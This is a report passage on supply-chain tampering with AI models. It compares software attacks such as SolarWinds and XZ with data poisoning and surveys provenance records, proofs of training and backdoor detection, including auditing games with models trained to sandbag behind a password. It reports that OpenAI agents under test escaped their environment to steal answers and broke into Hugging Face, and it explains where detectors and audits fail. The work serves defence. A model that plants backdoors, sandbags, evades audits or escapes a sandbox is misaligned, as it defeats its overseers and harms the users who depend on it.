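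CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the attackers later left on a build server. Every second, it looked for the program that compiles Orion. When a build started, the tool swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish, and put the original back. It also ran an integrity check, comparing hashes to make sure the swap wouldn't break the build and alert the developers.

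SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. The signature was valid and correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds and had not been changed since signing. The company began sending the backdoored update to customers in March 2020, according to Pearce's *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*.

Reviewing the stored source code wouldn't have helped, because it was clean before and after each build. An SBOM would have listed the right components. In-toto records might have exposed the swap, but only if something the intruders didn't control had hashed the file just when the compiler read it. A hash from a minute earlier or later would have matched the original.

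An independent rebuild had the best chance of catching the tampering. If SolarWinds had built the same source on a separate, clean machine, the second copy would have lacked about 4,000 lines of code. That assumes Orion's build was reproducible enough for the difference to stand out. Customers couldn't have done this, because they didn't have the source. Starting every build in a fresh environment would also have made it harder for the tool to stay in place, although intruders who controlled the build platform could have got around that.

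The security company FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, discovered the backdoor in SolarWinds' software. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told Congress that the company received an alert in late November 2020 because an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Employees often do this when a popular new phone comes out, but staff asked the employee, who hadn't registered one. More than 100 people worked on the investigation. After exhausting nearly every other lead on how the intruders had got in, they took apart the entire SolarWinds program and found the backdoor. SC Media reported that SolarWinds had earlier received two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, appeared to be related to the attack.

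### XZ Utils: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone calling themselves Jia Tan took over much of the work. Jia Tan first sent a harmless improvement in October 2021. The following spring, several other accounts, probably fake, began complaining about slow progress and pressing Collin for a new maintainer. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and began publishing releases in March 2023.

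In February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor in two parts. The larger part went into the public source code, disguised as compressed test files. Many of the project's test files had long been documented as having no readable source, so nobody was likely to examine new ones closely. The smaller part, a script that unpacked and installed the backdoor, went only into the release archive, the bundle of files that many Linux distributions download to build the program. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

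Signatures offered no protection because Jia Tan was authorized to sign releases. Requiring a second approver might have helped, but the approver would have been reviewing a test file that wasn't meant to be readable. An attacker willing to invent several supporters could also have tried to make one of them the approver.

An SBOM would have helped only afterwards, in finding the affected systems, and it might not have done even that. On those systems, the remote login program OpenSSH used a component called libsystemd, which used the XZ library. An SBOM for OpenSSH that listed only top-level dependencies, the minimum the EU will require, would have omitted XZ.

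Building from the public source instead of the release archive would have left out the script and disabled the backdoor. The Arch Linux distribution switched to this method when the news broke. Comparing the archive with the public source is of limited use because, as Malka notes, legitimate archives often contain extra files too.

Malka tested a better check. He built XZ once from the archive and once from the public source, then compared the finished programs. They were identical for both a clean version and the backdoored one, because the script installed the backdoor only when it detected a build for certain Linux distributions, and Malka's system, NixOS, wasn't one of them. When he changed a setting to imitate one, the infected library came out 48 kilobytes larger. A rebuild can miss a backdoor if nobody recreates the conditions that activate it, just as testing a model can miss one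 if the test set lacks the trigger.

No control found the backdoor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a database developer reports noticing that remote logins used too much processing power and that a tool that checks how programs use memory was giving errors. A login attempt that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to the XZ library and published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the first infected release and before most distributions had adopted it.

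### A package attack with accurate build records

Both of those attacks happened in projects without the newer kind of signed build record. An attack in May 2026 tested such records directly. TanStack is a collection of components for building websites, which its developers publish on npm, a public registry for JavaScript software. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how the attacker used the project's own release system:

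1. The attacker proposed a change to the code. A badly configured automatic check ran the attacker's code with the project's own privileges, before anyone had approved it.
2. That code put poisoned files into a shared cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. The official release process loaded those files. They copied a temporary credential from the server's memory and used it to sign and publish malicious packages.

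The attacker published 84 malicious package files, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral. The TanStack packages carried valid build records that named the correct source, release process and platform, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted them.

Some reports described the records as L3. The SLSA project replies that the platform met only L2, and that L3 forbids both the shared cache and the exposed credential. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the L3 requirements do forbid both. A valid record doesn't show which level the build platform meets, so an assessor should ask. The project also concedes that no check on the record could have helped once the attacker's code was running inside the trusted process.

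The attack left other evidence, since packages appeared on npm during both release runs even though the runs ended in failure. An alert for this could have exposed the attack within minutes, but standard tools don't check for it. An independent rebuilder would have produced a clean copy because it wouldn't have loaded the poisoned cache.

### How training data differ from source code

Specialists who read the code hidden in Orion could see that it contacted a server, ran commands and deleted files. An altered scan contains no instructions, and its effect depends on what a model learns from it together with many other scans. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists recognised only about a third of the synthetic images made from real ones. The number sequences in the subliminal learning experiments contain nothing to recognise. The closest equivalent in software is XZ's test files, which reviewers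 couldn't read either. But a computer had to unpack those files into ordinary commands before they could do any harm, and Freund could read the commands.

Software builds are also much easier to repeat than training runs. Malka rebuilt the core packages of NixOS as they stood on 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. XZ came out identical every time, though one or two other packages differed in 12 of the 17 sets. Even without tampering, two training runs rarely produce identical weights. Developers can make some small runs repeatable by keeping the random choices the same, but repeating the training of a large language model would be extremely expensive.

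Even exact repetition would help less than it does in software. If a hospital's altered scans are in the recorded dataset, a second training run on that dataset will learn from them too, and the two models will match. The same happens if both runs start from the same poisoned pre-trained model. Malka describes a similar weakness in software, where a compromised compiler could insert the same backdoor into both builds, but considers such an attack extremely complex. Poisoning the data before anyone records it takes much less skill.

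Software users can consult public lists of known vulnerabilities. The XZ backdoor was listed as CVE-2024-3094, and anyone could check whether they had version 5.6.0 or 5.6.1. No widely used list exists for poisoned training documents. A list of their hashes would be easy to evade, because changing one comma gives a document a new hash. A list of poisoned models would be more useful, but it would miss every fine-tuned copy.

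The number of contributors matters as well. XZ had two maintainers, and its version history linked every change to an account. That didn't stop Jia Tan, but it let investigators reconstruct more than two years of activity within days. A billion web pages contain text by people who never asked to contribute to a model, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are. A fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples from one labelling firm is much closer to software, since the firm can record who wrote each example and have a second person approve it.

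Software can be repaired quickly. Debian, a Linux distribution, went back to an older version of XZ the same day Freund privately reported the problem. But deleting 250 documents from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The developer can return to a model from before the poisoning, if there is one. Otherwise they have to retrain, or try to remove the behaviour and hope that it worked.

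The XZ backdoor was exposed because it slowed logins by making the computer do extra work. A poisoned model would probably not cause a similar delay, because it usually performs the same calculations as a clean model of the same design, with different numbers.

### Whether software rules are also mostly paperwork

This comparison arguably makes software checks look stronger than they are. NIST's framework is a set of recommendations. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer using internal control declares "on its sole responsibility" that its product complies, much as the company selling the CV tool does under the AI Act, though listed products such as firewalls face stricter procedures. At SLSA's L1, anyone can forge the record, and even at L2 forging it "may be easy". Few organisations can check every record for every component they use, so SLSA suggests relying on a summary signed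 by a verifier they trust. An alert about a phone exposed the SolarWinds attack and a slow login exposed the XZ backdoor, after compliance procedures had missed both.

This argument is largely right about compliance files. In 2028, a software manufacturer's file will consist mostly of the manufacturer's own statements, so even a complete file will be weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the product. AI rules shouldn't have to detect tampering better than software rules do.

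The gap between software and AI models is much wider once somebody suspects tampering. FireEye could take Orion apart and find the malicious code, and Freund could trace a half-second delay to a particular script. Both could show exactly what they had found, and others could confirm it independently. A hospital that suspects its pneumonia software can compare error rates and re-read scans, but it can't point to the line in the model that makes it miss a case of pneumonia. Independent rebuilds also let people check software without relying on the producer's word, but most AI models have no practical equivalent.

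### Which software checks help in the five cases

| Case | Software checks that carry over | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outside planting | Hashes that fix the version of each download | The first recorded version may already be poisoned, and nobody can review a billion pages |
| Supplier tampering | Signed deliveries; a second labeller in the role of code reviewer | A signature on false labels is still valid |
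| Insider tampering | Change history, second approval, isolated training runs | An insider may alter data before the first record |
| Inherited tampering | The publisher's signature; a list of parent models | Users rarely have the data to rebuild the parent model |
| Provider tampering | Independent rebuild | The provider controls the data, and honest runs can differ |

Software checks are best suited to insider tampering because the developer controls the systems the insider works on. An employee could still use the SolarWinds method, swapping in a poisoned dataset when training starts and restoring the original when it ends, and hash checks before and after would both match. To catch this, the training system has to hash the data as it reads them, on a machine the employee can't alter. The TanStack attack shows that the employee's own code also mustn't be able to reach the key that signs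 the record. The XZ attack shows that the second approver needs to be a real, independent person who is able to understand what they are approving.

For suppliers and pre-trained models, signatures mainly show who delivered what, which stops a stranger from passing off a poisoned model as a well-known one. SLSA L2 records similarly protect against impostor packages. Bills of materials for AI and signed models extend these tools, but a hospital with a dishonest employee, or a publisher that doesn't know about a backdoor, will still produce a valid signature.

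XZ is also the nearest software equivalent of a provider that tampers with its own product, because Jia Tan published the official release. Outsiders could expose the tampering because they had the public source code, the finished program and the means to rebuild the program from the source. An AI provider that keeps its training data secret withholds the equivalent of the source code. Even if it publishes the data, as the developers of fully open models do, outsiders would need a great deal of computing power to check that the data produced the model.

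## Tying records to the data and the training run

A provenance file may not describe the data used to train the model it accompanies. Somebody may have changed the data after writing the file, or the developer may have trained the model on different data. Several techniques let an outside assessor check this without relying on the developer's word. The least demanding show that a file hasn't changed since a certain date, and the most demanding show that a particular dataset produced a particular model.

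### Hashing and signing each delivery

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives that string.

A label file might contain a single character, "1" if an X-ray shows pneumonia and "0" if it doesn't. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "1" starts with 6b86b273 and the hash of "0" starts with 5feceb66. In this example, the patient has pneumonia, so the correct label is 1.

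| Who changes the label | At delivery | At training | Hash check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider at the developer, after delivery | 1 (6b86b273…) | 0 (5feceb66…) | Mismatch |
| An employee at the hospital, before delivery | 0 (5feceb66…) | 0 (5feceb66…) | Match |

The model learns the same false label either way, but the hash check exposes only the insider.

An insider who can change both the data and the list of hashes can make them match again, so the hospital should keep its own copy of the hash or sign it with a key that the developer doesn't have. If everyone who handles the data checks the previous signature and adds their own, an investigator can later work out who held the data when it changed.

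Ordinary data preparation breaks this chain, because cropping an X-ray changes its hash. The developer can continue the chain by signing a record of the original hash, the cropping program and the new hash. An assessor can then run the program on a few originals and check whether the results have the recorded hashes.

For a large dataset, developers can use a Merkle tree. They hash each record, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. Changing any record changes the final hash. In a set of 100,000 X-rays, a hospital could prove that a particular scan was included by supplying about 17 other hashes, without revealing the other scans.

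*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) warns that signing datasets of up to several petabytes is difficult in practice, and suggests hashing and signing only a sample of the data blocks. This takes less work but can miss tampering. If the developer hashes a random 1% of the blocks, and an attacker doesn't know which ones, the attacker has a 99% chance of escaping detection after altering one block, but only an 8% chance after altering 250. Hashing everything may still be practical, since 1,000 processor cores, each hashing a gigabyte per second, could process a petabyte in less than 20 minutes.

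### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends the software list to models and datasets. Two software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already describe data. Safronov and colleagues compared them with their own proposal, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM):

| Format | What it can hold on a dataset | What Safronov and colleagues found missing |
|---|---|---|
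| SPDX | Name, file name, licence and checksums | The dataset's role, such as training or testing, and its history |
| CycloneDX | A component of type "data", with hashes and external references | Relationships between datasets, and a systematic link from a dataset to a model |
| TAIBOM | Hashes, source address, access time, licence and version, all signed | A procedure for withdrawing trust from a dataset that later proves to be poisoned |

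The comparison comes from TAIBOM's designers and somewhat understates what the other formats can do. Their summary lists SPDX and CycloneDX as having no tamper detection for datasets, although they acknowledge elsewhere that both formats can hold hashes. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, also has a dataset profile and can record which data a developer used to train a model. An assessor should check which version of a format the supplier used and which optional fields it filled in.

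TAIBOM's main addition is a chain of signed links. A signed record of the training run lists the datasets and training code and links them to the resulting weights. This would expose an insider who later edited the weights or replaced a dataset. But the link between data and weights is still a statement by whoever signed it, so a provider could train on one dataset and sign a record that lists another. Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" does not mean "secure", because their design assumes honest dataset providers and honest signers.

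In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) extend CycloneDX for secure research environments. Their format includes hashes of the model, the container (the packaged software environment) and the results. It describes the training data's source and access conditions in "structured metadata", which may not include a hash of the data. They warn that an attacker can forge an unsigned AIBOM without anyone noticing.

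Radanliev and colleagues tested their tool on a cancer prediction model in a simulated research environment and report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity". They checked whether others could recreate the software and its outputs but didn't plant poisoned data, so the figure doesn't show how well an AIBOM would reveal tampering.

### Signed models and public logs

A publisher can sign a model much as a software company signs a program. It hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes and signs the list. A hospital that checks the signature will detect any edit made to the weights since the release, including edits to fewer than ten neurons like those Microsoft demonstrated.

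A transparency log is a public list designed so that its operator can't secretly delete or rewrite an entry. Sigstore keeps one for software signatures. Suppose a company selling a face recognition system has to go to a notified body under the EU AI Act. If it published the hash of its training set in such a log before training, it can't later pass off a cleaned-up copy as the original, because the hash would differ. Publishing the hash doesn't disclose the faces. But the company could log the hash of a clean dataset and then train on a poisoned one, since the log doesn't record what happened on the training computers.

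### The break-in at Hugging Face

Many developers download datasets and models from Hugging Face without checking a signature. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the platform. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. While OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, they escaped the test environment to steal the answers.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that made the platform's data-processing software run commands. The dataset was meant to attack the computers, not to teach a model anything. The agent then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

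Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and verified that its own software packages were clean. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the agent read five customer datasets that appeared to be connected with the test (summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The company reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. These findings are fairly good evidence that no models or datasets were changed, but they come from the platform itself and cover only the actions it could recover. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, points out that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove that the agent lacked write access.

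An intruder with other aims might have altered a popular collection of X-rays. The intruder might also have been able to replace the hash on the same website, so anyone who downloaded the collection afterwards and checked it against that hash could have found a match. A hash that the user had noted in June would have exposed the change, as would a signature made with a key that the publisher kept elsewhere.

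### Repeating parts of the training run

An assessor could check whether the recorded data produced a model by repeating the training. This is realistic for the disability claims assistant, which a contractor fine-tuned on 20,000 examples. The agency would need the base model, the examples, the code and similar computers, and repeating the fine-tuning would cost about as much as it did the first time.

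Repeating the training of a large language model is another matter. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, calculate that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power for its audits as all AI developers combined. They propose a cheaper procedure, which they call proof of training data:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes with a random number to make a "seed". The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. Changing one item changes the entire order.
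2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point.
3. Afterwards, it gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier tests each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that the developer used just before saving it. Models briefly do better on text they have just seen than on similar unseen text, so a checkpoint without this advantage is suspicious.
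5. The verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next wherever something looks wrong, and measures how close the result is to the developer's version. Hardware causes small differences, so the verifier has to allow some margin.

The seed prevents a developer from working backwards from a finished model to an innocent-looking dataset. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) reports that other researchers had found ways to fool proof of learning, an earlier scheme that also relied on checkpoints.

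Testing 1% of the data in this way takes 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues simulated cheating on a language model with 124 million parameters and saw the memory effect in models of up to a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

The procedure is much weaker against small amounts of extra data. The memory test can't find documents that the developer left out of the record, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Retraining can reveal them if the verifier picks the right part of the run. Choi and colleagues divided their run into 18 segments, and the smallest addition they tried was 5% of one segment, which was roughly 25 million tokens, or about 0.3% of the whole run. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, or one-sixtieth as many.

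A verifier who retrained two of the 18 segments, chosen at random, would use 11% of the original computing power and have an 11% chance of including a single tampered segment. Even if that segment were included, 250 documents might change the weights by less than the margin allowed for hardware differences. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. It is better suited to catching a developer that has concealed a large part of its data.

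The method also exposes the developer's data, weights and code to the verifier, and few companies would willingly share these. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from attempts at tasks, because nobody has the full data before training begins.

### Training inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can record what happens during training, so nobody has to repeat the training to check it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's administrators. The chip can also sign an attestation that contains a hash of the running program.

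*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current systems extend this protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train models. The main processor and the GPU each provide an attestation, and the GPU releases its keys only after both attestations pass a check. Encryption protects data moving between the chips.

A training program in such an environment could hash every record as it reads it, train the model, hash the finished weights and sign all the hashes together. This would catch an employee who used the SolarWinds method to swap datasets during training. An assessor should check that the attestation includes the hash of the data, because an attestation that covers only the program will be valid whatever data the program used.

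The slowdown seems modest when running a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7% for a model with eight billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. These figures don't carry over directly to training, where many GPUs constantly exchange updates and the system has to encrypt that traffic.

Older GPUs lack this protection, and training a large model entirely on a secure main processor is often impractical. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes having an ordinary GPU do most of the work while a secure processor recalculates random parts of it. If the secure processor rechecked 1% of the steps, it would usually miss a single false step, but would very probably catch at least one if there were hundreds.

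Attested training leaves no room for unrecorded data as long as the hardware is secure. That is less certain when the provider is the suspect, because a provider that owns the machines can open them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that manufacturers have given up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. An assessor should therefore put more trust in an attestation from a data centre that the provider doesn't control.

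### Mathematical proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a proof of training as one that convinces an outsider that the developer has a dataset that yields a particular model under a stated training procedure. The developer first commits to the dataset and the model by publishing short fingerprints of them that it can't later change. The outsider doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or repeat any training.

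Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, takes much less time to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports two to four minutes per step for models with three to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 1,000-step run would take about 34 to 69 hours on one GPU. A hospital or a public agency could wait that long for an important system, but proving a full pretraining run is still infeasible.

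A complete proof would stop a developer from secretly adding even one document. But the proof would be just as valid if the data were poisoned, and because the data stay secret, the person checking the proof couldn't look for the poison. An assessor would need both the proof and someone with permission to inspect the committed dataset. For a fine-tuned model, the proof also doesn't cover the base model, so a backdoor inherited from that model would remain.

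Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by having the developer prove a finished model's test scores instead of each training step. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how the model scores on them. The main calculations take 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training took. The method prevents a developer from submitting one model and testing another. The paper's full title includes the term "proof of training", but the method doesn't show which data the model learned from.

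### Which tampering each technique can expose

| Technique | Tampering it can expose | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures on data | Insider changes after delivery; changes between supplier and developer | Anything altered before the first hash |
| Signed AIBOM | The same, plus later changes to weights; it can also name the parent model | False statements by the signer |
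| Signed model | Inherited tampering that happened after release | Backdoors present at release |
| Partial retraining | Large undeclared additions by an insider or the provider | 250 documents, and small edits to weights |
| Attested training | Swaps by an insider; undeclared data, if the provider can't attack the chip | Poison in the recorded data or the parent model |
| Proof of training | Undeclared data, whether from an insider or the provider | Poison in the committed data or the parent model |

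None of these techniques would detect text that an outsider planted before the developer collected it, or labels that a hospital employee changed before delivery.

The more demanding techniques are still useful against a dishonest provider, because it can no longer train on one dataset and show the notified body another. It has to put the poisoned documents on record, although inspectors still have to find those 250 documents among perhaps a billion.

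### Official advice and actual use

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their foreign partners advises developers to use the simpler controls: track where data came from, verify the data with hashes, sign each revision and use trusted computing infrastructure. It also suggests that buyers consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contain no *known* compromised material. An honest supplier can sign that statement but can't guarantee that nobody has tampered with the data. The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't recommend that developers prove the recorded data produced the model.

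Many developers don't keep even a basic record. *Blueprints of Trust* reports that documentation was incomplete for more than half the repositories on Hugging Face, which held over 1.7 million models by mid-2025. The tools are also immature. Radanliev and colleagues cite research showing that programs that generate software bills of materials often produced different lists for the same software, so two honest suppliers could submit conflicting records.

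An assessor in 2026 can reasonably expect a supplier to hash its data on delivery, leave a copy of the hash with someone else and sign its models. For a small fine-tuning set, the assessor can also ask to repeat the training.

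## Testing the finished model for planted behaviour

When the records show no sign of tampering, an assessor can still examine the model itself. The main obstacle is that the assessor doesn't know what triggers the planted behaviour. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 125 trillion different three-token phrases, too many to test them all.

Researchers have developed several shortcuts:

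- Trigger search: software works backwards from the model's answers to find a phrase or a patch of pixels that abruptly changes them.
- Weight analysis: software looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, usually after learning from models known to be clean or poisoned.
- Reading internal activity: a model converts each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to an answer. Researchers look for activations that accompany planted behaviour.
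- Comparison: testers give the same inputs to the suspect model and a trusted one, and look for differences.
- Questioning: people or AI agents talk to the model and try to draw out behaviour that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

IARPA's TrojAI programme focused on trigger search and weight analysis. Between 2020 and 2024 it held competitive rounds, which Reese and colleagues describe in the programme's final report of January 2026. Research teams submitted detection software, and NIST ran it on a hidden mixture of clean and poisoned models. The first round used image classifiers. Later rounds covered question answering, object detection, malware detection and, from April 2024, large language models.

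In the April 2024 round, the best entries from four teams separated clean from poisoned models perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. Weaker backdoors mattered much less in an earlier question-answering round, where the typical detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05.

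An attacker can do harm with less than 95% reliability. Abtahi and colleagues put typical success rates for attacks on health care models at 60% or more, so the perfect scores may not apply to the attacks hospitals worry about.

Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, when testers had similar models for reference. Trigger search worked better than weight analysis on larger models but needed much more computing power. Detectors built for one kind of AI often failed on another, and many were sensitive to details such as how quickly the developer had trained the model. The programme didn't evaluate models with more than about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

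False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models can develop something like a backdoor by accident. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and trigger search will find that shortcut too. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". Finding one is still useful to a hospital, since an accidental shortcut can also harm patients, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

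Even a correctly recovered trigger can be hard to recognise. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI group used its software to reconstruct pictures of triggers from a poisoned image classifier. Survey participants then matched each picture to one of eight descriptions. Of these participants, 92% correctly identified a clownfish, but only 3% identified an apple, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

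Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or certification body to examine models before critical use. They also recommend checking data and model provenance, filtering inputs and monitoring models after deployment, because no single safeguard is enough. When a backdoor was found, the programme's repair methods reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain that the repaired model was clean.

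### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on three peculiarities of backdoored language models:

1. The models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. When researchers prompt a model with only the markers that normally open a conversation, it may reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
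2. A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the other words, and its answer becomes unusually predictable.
3. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out recurring phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code, which is a harder task because the code varies. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

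These are good results for a test that needs no reference models, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of these 13.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the extraction step on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. If somebody edits the weights directly, there may be no poisoned examples to memorise. Microsoft hasn't tested the scanner on models that handle images. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer who can reach a model only through the developer's servers can't use it. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

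### Looking inside a model and comparing it with another

Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple formula trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activations. Reese and colleagues tested probes on 40 language models. The probes distinguished active backdoors from normal behaviour with an average AUROC of 0.935 at whichever layer of the model worked best. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

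Training these probes required examples containing the real trigger, which an assessor wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites other probes, trained without such examples, that scored above 0.99 on models deliberately built to misbehave. Those probes detect when the behaviour is about to start, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it beforehand, when the trigger may never appear.

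It is also unclear how well researchers can identify the part of a model responsible for a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that almost perfectly separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts, but these features didn't necessarily control the response. In a similar TrojAI experiment on a question-answering model, researchers who knew the trigger couldn't isolate any feature related to it.

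Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one avoids some of these problems. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. They then run both models on 518 groups of varied prompts and read the groups where the two models differ most.

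One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The gap between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its ordinary-prompt average on prompts with the trigger, and 3.7 on prompts that only came close. Another backdoor required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask about policy. For that one, the gap was only 7.0 standard deviations above average on prompts with the trigger and 3.7 on those that came close.

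The method finds a backdoor only if the varied prompts include something close to the trigger, and the team had specified a few groups of such prompts in advance. The team argues that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That is plausible for a trigger such as Harry Potter, but less so for the name of a single clinic.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model without requiring the weights. The auditor gives both models the same tasks and needs only the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens to find the poisoned task. The agency that bought the disability claims assistant could try this, because anyone can download the assistant's base model. The audit might expose the bribed labeller's work, but not a backdoor in the base model, because both models would have it.

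### Blind auditing exercises

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to get high scores in training by improper means. The game included no models without a planted behaviour, so it didn't measure false alarms.

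A second game, run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, did include benign models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors received five models, two of which had been trained to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors didn't know how the models had been trained. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations, they identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign ones, partly because the benign models behaved in strange but harmless ways.

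The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, which is a useful finding for safety. But it sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been made to underperform.

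Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. Adding the best tool, a second AI that wrote varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

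Tools that used access to the weights to read or alter a model's internal activity improved the agent's results on some models and worsened them on others. None matched the best tool that used only prompts. Sometimes a tool revealed relevant evidence but the agent misread it. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these results don't include a false alarm rate either.

### What access to the training data adds

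The clearest evidence on access comes from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025). The paper studies customers who secretly remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through a commercial service. An AI auditor examined eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each with every combination of tools. The attacks included a backdoor, harmful examples written in cipher, and subliminal learning. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that raised an alarm, at three false alarm rates.

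| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a safety test that the auditor could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and a programming tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

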